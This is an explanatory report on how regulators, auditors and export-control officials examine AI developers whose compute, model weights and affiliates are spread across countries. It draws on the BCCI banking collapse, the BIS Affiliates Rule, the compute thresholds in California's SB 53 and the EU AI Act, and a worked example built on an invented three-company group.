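# Auditing AI compute, models and subsidiaries held in other countries

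## What companies hold abroad and why it is hard to examine

A cross-border AI audit is an examination of an AI developer in which some of the evidence is outside the examiner's country. Developers build or rent data centres abroad because electricity or chips are easier to get there. They set up foreign companies to hire researchers or raise money, and they sell the finished models worldwide. Checking whether a developer obeys a law, keeps its safety promises or still has the chips it bought therefore means gathering evidence in more than one country. Financial auditors, bank supervisors and export-control officials have worked this way for decades, and much of the method comes from them. AI adds a difficulty because the trained model, the most valuable thing to examine, is a file that its holder can copy to another country in an afternoon.

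### Compute, models and affiliates

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform. Calculation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and laws set thresholds by the total number of FLOPs a developer used to train a model. Chips are bulky, hot and fixed in place, but their owner, the operator of the building and the customer who uses them remotely may be three companies from three countries.

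Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi, is the best-known case. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco from the United States and SoftBank from Japan, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first advanced chips had reached the country by May and that the wider campus could "serve roughly half the world's population" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). Under that plan, the chips are in one country, the developer is in another and the users are in dozens of others. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still due within the year, and it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

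Renting separates the parties further. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run, according to unnamed insiders in The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The insiders also said that Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so when a Chinese client wants a model tuned on its own records, that part of the training takes place in China. One model can therefore be trained in two countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

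A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds a copy can run it. Most customers have only API access, which means they send inputs over a network and receive outputs without seeing the weights. A developer can keep its master copy in California, run a second copy in Abu Dhabi and sell the outputs to a hospital in Lyon that doesn't know where they were produced. Some developers, including Alibaba, publish weights for anyone to download, and it then makes little sense to ask where the model is located.

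An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Manus, an AI start-up from Wuhan, moved its registration to Singapore in 2025 to get round American limits on investment in Chinese AI, and the American company Meta then bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal, and for a time they barred Manus's founders from leaving China, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. An auditor who read only the company register would have looked in Singapore for the people in charge, who were in China and within reach of its authorities.

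### How developers train and serve a model, and what traces remain

A model's weights start as random numbers. Software feeds the model text in batches, the model predicts the next piece of each text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results, so large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Periodically, the software saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, so that a crash does not erase all the run's progress. The developer then trains the last checkpoint further, usually for less time, to make the model follow instructions or solve problems, and may do this on other chips in another country. Finally, an operator serves the model by loading copies of the finished weights onto chips, which process users' requests and return answers.

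Several different parties hold records of these assets. A chip purchase produces invoices, serial numbers, shipping papers and sometimes an export licence, and both buyer and seller keep copies. A rental produces a lease. The local utility meters the power. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts, and roughly double that with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so 10,000 of them at full load need about 14 megawatts. At larger scale, the load would be impossible to hide. By The National's calculation, Stargate's first gigawatt alone, running at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres do now. But a power bill does not show whose model the chips were used for.

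Logs from the software that assigns work to chips show which job ran where and for how long. Training logs show the program's progress, and serving logs show requests. But the company under examination writes and stores these logs, and can delete them. An examiner can test what a model does using its checkpoints and final weights, but cannot reliably determine from these files which chips produced them or in which country.

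### Who examines, and what each wants to know

A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, enforces a law and wants to know whether a company broke it. Bank supervisors call the regulator in the parent company's country the home regulator and the one in the country of the foreign operation the host regulator, and the same terms fit AI groups. A regulator can also be neither, because the EU, for example, is a market for models that American companies hold in America. In 2026 it had to wait for access to one of them, Anthropic's Mythos.

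A private auditor works under a contract, which the company may sign by choice or because the law requires it to hire an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the job as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging its practices against relevant standards. The paper argues that this requires non-public material: the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of compute, governance records and interviews with staff. It grades audits on four levels of assurance, of which the lowest corresponds to the best current practice and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. It concedes that the top two levels are not yet feasible. This is a serious gap for a group with sites in several countries, because at the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company supplies, and a data centre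 that the company leaves off its list may never be examined.

Auditors also do not agree on what to ask for. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard for a rigorous AI audit exists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that a million documents are as useless as none if there is no one to explain them: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." In a multinational group, those people work for different employers in several countries.

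Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models by agreement with the developer. They examine what a model can do, especially whether it could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and have little interest in who owns the chips. Their position is weak because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, wants to know where American chips are and who uses them. Its officials travel abroad to confirm both, in visits called end-use checks. They have inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities suspect of helping Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that the company said in November 2026 that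 it had cooperated with the inspections and had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its processors. Because Megaspeed chose and pays the firm, that inventory is weaker evidence than a count by BIS.

Business Standard reports that a BIS rule due to take effect on November 19, 2026 requires companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences for advanced chips, and that it also covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing remotely to customers in restricted countries such as China. An honest count of chips may therefore no longer be enough, because a chip can be where its owner declared it and still be used by a customer whom the rule excludes.

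### Making rules abroad and gathering evidence abroad

International law gives states much more freedom to regulate conduct abroad than to investigate it there. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) distinguishes between the powers to make rules, judge breaches in court, and enforce the rules by compulsion.

The classic authority on whether a state may make rules for conduct abroad is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people, property and acts outside their territory. Ryngaert notes in *International jurisdiction law* that states are more cautious in practice and cite a recognised ground. Two grounds matter most for AI. The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own companies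 wherever they act. The territorial principle allows a state with a large market to set conditions for entry, and so influence conduct abroad, as the EU did when it required foreign technology companies to follow its data protection rules. On the same basis, the EU can make rules for a model that a Californian company trained in Abu Dhabi, as long as the company sells it in Europe.

When a state enforces its rules abroad, it may not "perform a governmental act" in another state's territory without that state's consent, according to Oxman. An official who enters a foreign data centre to count chips or copy logs is performing such an act, and an invitation from the company does not replace the host government's consent. American inspectors of audit firms waited years for that consent from China. A private auditor is not a state agent and can usually make the visit, though local secrecy law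 may still stop the auditor from taking anything out of the country.

The law is less clear when the official stays at home and reaches the evidence over a network. *Data Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, quotes a rule that applies the old principle to computer systems by requiring a state to have either the foreign government's consent or a specific authority in international law. This rule is hard to apply to data, which has no definite location. Many states prefer to order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over what it holds abroad, and lawyers dispute whether that counts as enforcement on foreign soil.

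Corporate groups complicate this further because a company may face claims of jurisdiction from the state that registered it, the state where it has its seat and, for some purposes, the state of whoever controls it. Other governments protested when the United States tried to enforce its export restrictions on the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Oxman records that some states passed blocking statutes, laws that forbid cooperation with foreign authorities.

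*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how much compute a state could reach through the nationality of companies. It uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total by value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes so little. These percentages are only a first estimate, since investment is a rough proxy for computing capacity and the sample is limited to what researchers could find in the press. I think it is equally important that the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment.

 

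Even where the operator is known, a government with a legal claim may be unable to compel access. Richardson and colleagues point out that its ability to do so depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with the other states involved.

### What each side wants to protect

Examiners want complete evidence because a site they don't see may be the one that matters. Companies fear that an examination will leak model weights or training methods. A thief who copies the weights has the whole product, and training methods are trade secrets that a competitor could use immediately. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise used in other industries, in which a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

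How much a company may hold back is already in dispute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have nearly the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive passages, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a first offer with such a clause had "already lost the game". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle, expects redactions to depend on politics and commerce. A corporate group that operates in several countries will have more grounds for redaction, because each country's secrecy laws provide some.

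Governments hosting these assets also have reason to resist, since one that built a data centre to escape foreign influence will not readily admit foreign inspectors to it. Many host states now pursue sovereign AI, which *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough independence over data, compute, models and safety controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the worry behind this, that dependence on foreign-owned or foreign-located data centres exposes a country to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference.

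Audits in the Gulf are also difficult for a military reason, because the precise list of sites and equipment that an auditor normally requests first would also be useful to an attacker. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. By September the UAE was reworking the larger campus into a network of smaller, better defended sites, according to Reuters reporting cited by The National.

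A developer's home state may treat its models as strategic assets. Hindustan Times reports that China has banned the export of AI technologies, including frontier models and source code. A foreign regulator that asks a Chinese developer for a copy of its weights may therefore be asking it to commit a crime. The United States has concentrated its controls on chips, which can make it more willing to help an examiner, because the US government also wants to know where the chips went.

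### An invented group

Every worked example uses the same invented group of three companies, with the same figures. All three companies work on one model, which the group sells in the EU.

| Company | Location | Chips | Part in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | California | None counted in the example | Designs the model, keeps the master copy of the weights, sells API access |
| Data-centre subsidiary | United Arab Emirates | 10,000 H100-class, which it owns | Runs the main training |
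| Research affiliate | Singapore | 2,000 H100-class, which it rents | Runs experiments and later training |

The EU's regulator, which is neither the home nor the host regulator here, can set conditions for selling the model in Europe and penalise the parent for breaking them, but it cannot inspect anything in the United States, the UAE or Singapore without that country's consent. BIS can attach conditions to the export licence for the 10,000 chips, but it still needs Emirati consent to send someone to count them. All 2,000 chips that the group uses in Singapore belong to a data-centre company, which has other customers and other confidential information to protect. An auditor hired by the parent has no right of access to that company unless the lease or a separate agreement grants one.

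The three companies also keep separate records of their money, chips and training runs, and no one outside can see all the records together. If the main training takes place in the UAE and the later training in Singapore, the logs in each country cover only part of the training. An examiner with only one set would see less training than went into the model sold in the EU.

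## Listing the companies, chips and models in a group

A cross-border audit begins with a list of the companies in the group, the chips each owns or rents, and the models and training runs each has worked on, since the examiner can't see all the records without knowing which companies keep them. The developer usually writes the first version because no one else knows enough to. The examiner then compares it with outside records, such as company registers, chip sellers' invoices and export licences.

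An examiner has to check the list in both directions. An examiner who traces entries in the list to the chips themselves will find out if any listed chips don't exist, but will never find chips that the developer left off. To find those, the examiner has to start from an outside record, such as an export licence for 10,000 processors, and look for the processors in the list.

### Building the inventory

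The examiner starts with ownership, which determines whose chips and models belong in the list. The examiner charts the group with the percentage of each shareholding, and adds each company's directors, the people who can sign for its bank account and the place where its managers work. Managers may work outside the country where the company is registered, as with Manus, which was registered in Singapore but had founders in China. The examiner also asks about companies that the group has recently sold or closed, to find out where their chips and checkpoints went.

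Each company then lists its chips by type, number, serial number and building, with the owner in one column and the user in another. In the invented group, the Emirati subsidiary owns and uses its 10,000 chips, while the Singapore affiliate uses 2,000 that belong to its landlord. The parent owns no chips, but it rented cloud capacity in the United States for the early part of the main training run, before the run moved to the Emirates. A list of only the hardware the group owns would leave out both the American capacity and the Singapore chips. Adding up the companies' lists can also count some chips twice. If the subsidiary lent 1,000 chips to the affiliate, both might list them.

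All the companies should make their lists as of the same day. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's 1992 report on the collapsed bank BCCI, cites testimony from John Heimann, a former chief supervisor of US national banks. He said that some people who owned both state-chartered and nationally chartered banks used to move assets between them before examinations to improve the results. Regulators ended the practice by coordinating their examinations. A checkpoint or a rental contract can be transferred overnight, though racks of servers are harder to move than securities.

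The list of models needs an entry for every training run, including failed ones. Each entry gives the checkpoint from which the run started, the chips it used, its dates, its total FLOPs and the checkpoint it produced. The examiner can then trace the model on sale back through each run to the first random weights. There is less outside evidence for training runs than for chips. Cloud bills and leases show that someone paid for computing at the time of a run, and some developers have to file compute estimates with a regulator, but outsiders normally have no record of the run itself.

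The last step is to match entries between companies. If one company in the group sends money, chips, computing time or a file of weights, another should have a record of receiving it. When the Emirati subsidiary sends a checkpoint to Singapore, its log should show the date and the file's hash, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. Singapore's log should show the same hash, and then a training run that starts from that checkpoint. If a run in Singapore starts from a checkpoint that nobody recorded sending, either someone forgot to log a transfer or the group trains models at a site that is not on the list.

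Matching two companies' records catches mistakes and concealment by one of them, but not the same false entry made in both sets of books by companies under the same management. For important transfers, the examiner therefore also needs a record from someone outside the group, such as the freight company or the landlord.

### Tests of control

The chart should include every company the group controls, but laws test control differently. Under a majority-ownership test, a company belongs to the group if the group holds at least half of it (some laws require more than half). Examiners can easily apply this test from documents, and they will usually agree on the answer. But an investor can control a company while owning much less than half of it. Suppose the Californian parent held 45% of the Singapore affiliate, appointed most of its board and was its only customer, while the founders held the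 other 55%. The test would then exclude the affiliate, along with its 2,000 chips and its part of the training.

Under a common-control test, a company belongs to a group because of who runs it, not who holds its shares. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines affiliates this way and includes control through intermediaries. The definition also covers sister companies with no shares in each other, such as two laboratories owned by one investor. Common control can be hard to prove, because the company can dispute whether influence amounts to control, and the person at the top may use nominees, who hold shares in their own names on someone else's behalf.

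Contracts can also tie companies together without any shareholding. Chinese internet companies have long used them to give foreign investors the profits of firms whose shares those investors may not own. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer in a way that can include several legal entities in formal partnership. The Singapore affiliate would then count even if the parent owned none of it, as long as the two had agreed to develop the model together. Two companies with only an unwritten understanding might not be covered. A looser contract test would wrongly include the Singapore landlord, which rents chips to many customers and has no part in designing the model.

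An examiner can apply all three tests for the inventory and note which ones each company meets. Which companies count depends on the applicable law, but the examiner will still know that the others exist.

### BCCI and its separate books

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) is the classic case of a group that no examiner could see as a whole. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972. Its holding company and one of its two main banks had charters in Luxembourg, and the other had one in Grand Cayman. Abedi and his senior managers ran the whole group from London.

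According to *The Regulators*, none of the three places supervised the whole group. Luxembourg did not, because BCCI did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of the other two. Luxembourg said that 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction.

BCCI split its audit in the same way. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, and Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. For more than a decade, neither firm had the right to examine everything or objected to the arrangement. Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, later testified that anyone who knew only one company's side of a transaction within the group could get half a picture.

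The other half contained invented loans, deposits that BCCI had not recorded, and money that went in circles through its affiliates. It also contained a Washington banking group, later called First American. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved the group's takeover by a company with Middle Eastern shareholders. The shareholders and their lawyers had assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase, which was untrue. By 1990 BCCI had about $850 million in loans secured on the shares of the company that owned First American, and many of the borrowers were BCCI's nominees.

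In the mid-1970s, a young man of modest means applied to take over a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann, then New York State's chief banking regulator, looked into him and found that BCCI had two auditors, no central regulator and no consolidated financial report. He concluded that nobody could determine BCCI's true financial position, and he stopped the application without needing evidence of fraud.

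The Bank of England took longer to understand the structure. In December 1985 its examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices, and one later wrote that the real head office was on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street. That year Luxembourg proposed that BCCI form a separate British company, but the Bank of England, which would have become the lead regulator, discouraged the idea. Luxembourg then pressed for a college of regulators, a committee of supervisors from the countries concerned, which first met in April 1988. Its members heard about BCCI's largest loans but did not examine them in detail.

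By then Price Waterhouse was auditing the whole group. It had done so since 1987, after Ernst & Whinney demanded the entire audit in 1986 and later resigned. The fraud continued, and the firm kept approving the accounts. Many years later a British disciplinary body fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, plus £825,000 in costs, over its Cayman office's audits for 1987 to 1989. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006) reports that the audits had not properly disclosed that BCCI and another Cayman group, ICIC, were related parties. An auditor with access to every company on the list can still be misled if the list does not show which outside companies are connected to the group.

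BCCI's fraud came out through an informant, its auditors and a local prosecutor. An employee tipped off the auditors, Price Waterhouse, in October 1989, as Blackhurst reports in *'Deep Throat' started rout of BCCI*. In April 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that some transactions in the Cayman affiliates were "false and deceitful". The Bank of England decided to keep BCCI open and let it move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi. The government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family had large deposits at BCCI, agreed to put in $1.2 billion and guarantee the losses. The Bank of England also withheld from the Federal Reserve what it knew about the First American loans, which delayed the American investigation by about eight months.

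In November 1990 the Manhattan district attorney's office told the Federal Reserve that an auditors' report described those loans. A Federal Reserve examiner read the report in London in December, and a formal investigation began in January 1991. Until late June, the plan was to reorganise BCCI as three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, which would have made separate books official. On June 22 Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a draft report that described fraud on a significant scale, and regulators closed BCCI internationally on July 5. A year later, eighteen important witnesses and many of the records were still in Abu Dhabi, where American investigators could not reach them.

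### The supervisory rules after BCCI

The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991 barred a foreign bank from entering the United States unless a home supervisor oversaw the whole group and the bank agreed to give American regulators whatever information they wanted about it. In July 1992 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from the large financial centres agree on common rules, turned similar ideas into four standards, published as *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups*. Under these standards, a home supervisor should receive information on the group's worldwide operations, confirm that it is reliable, and be able to prevent corporate structures that hinder supervision. Both home and host supervisors must consent before a bank opens abroad. Each should be able to gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's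 country. A host supervisor that finds any of this missing may keep the bank out, or may let it in under restrictions if the host supervises the local operation itself.

The European Union followed in June 1995 with a directive that the FCA, a British regulator, lists as the *Post-BCCI Directive*. According to its recitals, authorities should refuse or withdraw a financial firm's authorisation if the firm's close links to other people or companies would prevent effective supervision. Authorities don't need proof that the firm has done anything wrong, so the directive turns Heimann's decision of the 1970s into a general rule. A banking directive that the European Union adopted in 2000 also requires a bank to keep its head office in its home state and operate there, which would have ruled out BCCI's combination of a Luxembourg charter and a London headquarters.

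*The Regulators* pointed out that the American act would still admit a bank from a country whose supervisor did little, and that it could not reach information held by people or institutions outside the Federal Reserve's jurisdiction. Supervisors also had trouble applying the 1992 standards, and a working group proposed remedies in the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996). The Committee has since replaced those standards.

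AI regulation so far has no equivalent of the home supervisor in banking, who must examine the whole group. An examiner of the invented group would be in roughly the same position as Luxembourg in 1985, with a legal interest in one part of the group and no other regulator responsible for the whole. The close-links rule may be the easiest part of banking supervision to borrow, because it puts the burden on the company. A regulator that controls access to a market could refuse a developer whose structure makes the inventory impossible to check, without having to show what the structure was hiding.

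### The American 50 percent rule

Export controls have a similar problem with affiliates. BIS, the agency that administers them, keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Exporters traditionally searched the list for the customer's name, so a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company passed unless it was listed too. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS said it wanted to stop restricted parties from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

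National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies add up to 50%, so the company they own is covered. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company and the holding company owns 50% of a data-centre operator, the operator is covered, although the listed company's economic share of it is only 30%. Coverage depends on ownership, not control, so a listed company with a 49% stake and most of the board seats does not automatically bring its affiliate under the restrictions. However, under a warning sign that BIS added to its guidance, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but can't find out how much, must settle the question, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies.

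An exporter under this rule has to draw the same ownership chart as an auditor. In the worked example, the exporter would need to check who owns the Singapore landlord. If listed parties owned half of it, new shipments of controlled chips to its data centre could require a licence even though the landlord itself was not listed.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade agreement in which China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earths. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, when the two governments' extended trade truce also ends. BIS has neither repealed the rule nor changed its substance, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), and the requirements will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a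 negotiating tool, which makes the date hard to rely on. Exporters must still comply with a separate, older 50% rule for companies under US financial sanctions, which the suspension does not affect.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) says that both American companies confirmed this. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with suspected links to China's military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in an American court.

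The sales were legal. The Atlantic Council explains that a listed parent could obtain access through an unlisted company in Singapore because the 1260H list restricts what the Pentagon buys and the export controls on AI services did not extend to the subsidiaries. Bringing back the Affiliates Rule would not necessarily change this, because it extends restrictions from the Entity List and certain military and sanctions lists, but not from the 1260H list. An examiner who finds a "listed" company on an ownership chart therefore has to check which list it is on and what that list restricts.

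The developers disagree about how much ownership should matter. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). Anthropic bans Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

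OpenAI's position has some merit, because a Singapore company may have legitimate uses for a model and OpenAI can close its account if it breaks the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API users connected with Alibaba over suspected distillation. But monitoring begins only after the customer has access, and it depends on the developer knowing which accounts belong together. Anthropic's stricter policy also depends on this knowledge, because an ownership ban doesn't stop a customer who gives a false name. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with its model Claude.

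The Atlantic Council draws a comparison with spyware companies, which set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market. The Council recommends that governments regulate the network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors as a whole, require disclosure of the real owners along the chain, and track the people who run restricted companies when they move to new ones. Tracking people is probably the most useful of these for an inventory, since a director's name can connect two companies that have no recorded shareholder in common.

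### Adding up compute and revenue

Once the examiner knows which companies worked on a model, it can add up their compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The provider can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and explain how it estimated the compute (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The examiner can compare that filing with the companies' own lists.

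SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher. A developer is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A frontier developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

In the invented group, each company declares the compute that it used on the one model.

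| Company | Declared training compute | Share of the EU threshold (10^25) | Share of California's threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, California | 7.0×10^25 FLOP | 700% | 70% |
| Data-centre subsidiary, UAE | 2.0×10^25 FLOP | 200% | 20% |
| Research affiliate, Singapore | 0.6×10^25 FLOP | 60% | 6% |
| Total | 9.6×10^25 FLOP | 960% | 96% |

The total training compute for the model that the group sells in Europe is almost ten times the EU threshold and just below California's. An examiner with only the Singapore figure would wrongly conclude that the training fell below the EU threshold.

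Whether a regulator may use the total depends on the wording of each law. The EU test applies to the model's cumulative compute, whoever supplied it, so the three figures can be added together without a rule on affiliates. The Act's recitals also count fine-tuning done before release. A group might still argue that each stage is a separate company's modification of someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Singapore's 0.6×10^25 is under 7% of the 9.0×10^25 that came before it, and the Emirati share is only 29% of the Californian one, so neither foreign company would count as a provider on this argument. The argument would not help the parent, though, because the parent sells the finished model in the EU, and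 that model is the product of all three stages.

SB 53 is less clear. It explicitly adds affiliates' revenue but has no matching phrase for compute, and it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use. Suppose the Singapore affiliate used another 0.5×10^25 FLOP to train the model further. The total would be 10.1×10^25, above the threshold, but the largest single contribution would still be 7.0×10^25. The parent could argue that no one person had used enough. California could answer that the threshold measures the model and that the parent directed all of the training. California's reading fits the law's purpose better, since otherwise any large developer could avoid the law by setting up subsidiaries, but the text leaves the question open. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California still has to decide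 which companies the law should cover as it implements it. New York and Illinois have modelled similar frameworks on SB 53.

Casper and colleagues would close this gap by treating companies that have agreed to build a model together as one developer. Their compute would be counted together, and passing a checkpoint from one company to another would not restart the count. Openly available models that a developer gets for free would normally be exempt, because the compute used to train them may be unknown. But a group could use this exemption to publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave the earlier training out of its count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count any model that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

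Casper and colleagues' most contested principle is that developers should count all the compute a project used, including compute for discarded versions and for training other models whose outputs it learned from. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. By their account, this figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends a narrower count that excludes discarded branches and repeated calculations. This count is easier to produce and avoids arguments about which research belonged to which model. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, and ask developers for an itemised report that explains each estimate and exemption. They would exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as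 training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it.

A laboratory with $300 million in sales and a sister company with $250 million together exceed SB 53's revenue limit, although neither does alone. But if the Emirati subsidiary bills its parent for computing and the parent pays out of its customers' fees, adding the two companies' revenue counts that money twice. Accountants remove such internal sales from group accounts. SB 53 refers to the companies' collective "annual gross revenues", and it is debatable whether that total should include them. If the matching of transactions has identified the internal bills, the examiner can report totals with and without them.

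Whether California's law applies to the invented group could depend on which compute is counted. The declared total is 0.4×10^25 FLOP below the threshold, so the group would be above it if the companies had understated their compute by a little over 4%. Separate estimates based on the capacity of the chips are rarely precise enough to detect an error that small. The Singapore affiliate also runs experiments, but its declaration covers only the later training of the model on sale. If the discarded experiments behind that model used more than 0.4×10^25 FLOP, the group would be above the threshold under Casper and colleagues' principles but below it under the Forum's. The logs needed to check how much compute those experiments used are in Singapore.

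## Legal powers to demand evidence from abroad

An inventory shows the examiner where the evidence is, but a company in Singapore doesn't have to hand over its logs just because a regulator in Brussels wants them. The examiner needs legal power over someone who can obtain the evidence, and that person may be in a different country from the evidence. For example, the Emirati subsidiary wrote the logs of the main training run, but the Californian parent can probably order it to send them.

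Four kinds of connection can give an examiner such a power. The table applies each of them to the invented group.

| Connection | Example | Who would receive the demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells in the examiner's market | EU AI Act | The parent, or the representative it must appoint in the EU | No right to enter foreign buildings |
| The group has an office in the examiner's country | EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Nobody, because the group has no EU office | Local staff may be unable to open the parent's files |
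| A company within the examiner's reach controls the data | US CLOUD Act | The parent's American cloud provider | Covers only certain service providers, mostly in criminal cases |
| A company has agreed to an audit | Lease, audit contract or export licence | Whoever signed it | Binds no one else |

### The EU AI Act, from Article 2 to Article 101

Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. In the hypothetical group, only the Californian parent sells the model there, so the parent is the "provider", the company that must meet the Act's obligations. The Commission would therefore address its demands to the parent, even for evidence held in Abu Dhabi or Singapore.

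Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. This documentation includes the computation and time used for training, but the Act does not require the addresses of the data centres. The representative can be an outside firm with no access to the provider's systems. It must resign and tell the AI Office why if it believes the provider is breaking the Act, so an examiner should ask whether an earlier representative has resigned.

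Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the invented group, the Commission could ask the parent for the Emirati job logs and the hashes of the checkpoints sent to Singapore. It would have to state why it needed them, for example to test the declared 9.6×10^25 FLOP.

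If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, a committee of member states. The European Commission's official text of *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The provider or its representative must supply what the Commission requests.

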